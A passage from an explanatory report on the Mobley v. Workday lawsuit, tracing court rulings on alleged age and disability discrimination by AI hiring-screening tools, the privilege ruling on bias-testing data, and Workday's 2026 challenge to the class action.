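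She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant its tools to discriminate, but she let the disparate impact claims proceed. She accepted the allegation about biased training data as plausible, together with the number and timing of the rejections, but did not decide whether it was true.

Later rulings widened the case:

- In May 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. She reasoned that whether Workday's system puts older applicants at a disadvantage is a question they all share, even if employers use its scores differently.
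- In March 2026 she held that federal age-discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, as HR Dive reported. She later refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.
- On 22 June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed, even for applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that under this law Workday is directly liable for its own conduct, so the applicants needn't show that its customers are liable too.

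The June ruling also let a claim about proxies go ahead. The claim is that the software can infer illness or disability from signs such as gaps in someone's employment history, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). If it succeeds, a hiring company that uses career breaks to screen applicants could face a legal problem even if nobody there had thought about disability.

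The law can require much less disclosure than morality does. Workday says publicly that it tests its tools for bias. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge decided that it did not have to give the applicants its testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results for legal advice. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise companies to put lawyers in charge of such tests to keep this protection. The protection has some merit, since companies might test less if every bad result could be used against them. But it also lets a company advertise its testing without showing what it found. The ruling does not require a company to do what Carla did, which was to tell the person who could act on the problem.

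The same decision contains a small example of the problem of many hands. The applicants wanted records from employers that use Workday. The judge found that Workday had no legal right to demand those records from its customers, but some of the outside organisations the applicants had approached told them to ask Workday.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to stop the applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's filings. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of them. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and each employer chooses whether to switch them on.

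Workday also says that applicants described the same results, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had used one of these features and at nearly 500 that had not. Stories from people who failed to get jobs can't show whether rejection rates were the same for similar jobs and applicants. If they were, this would count against the claim that the software caused the rejections. To find out whether the features disadvantage older applicants, someone would have to compare how often older and younger people succeed with the features on and off. Workday says that the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data the applicants obtained didn't include it.

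Judge Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools are biased, or whether their training data contributed to any bias.
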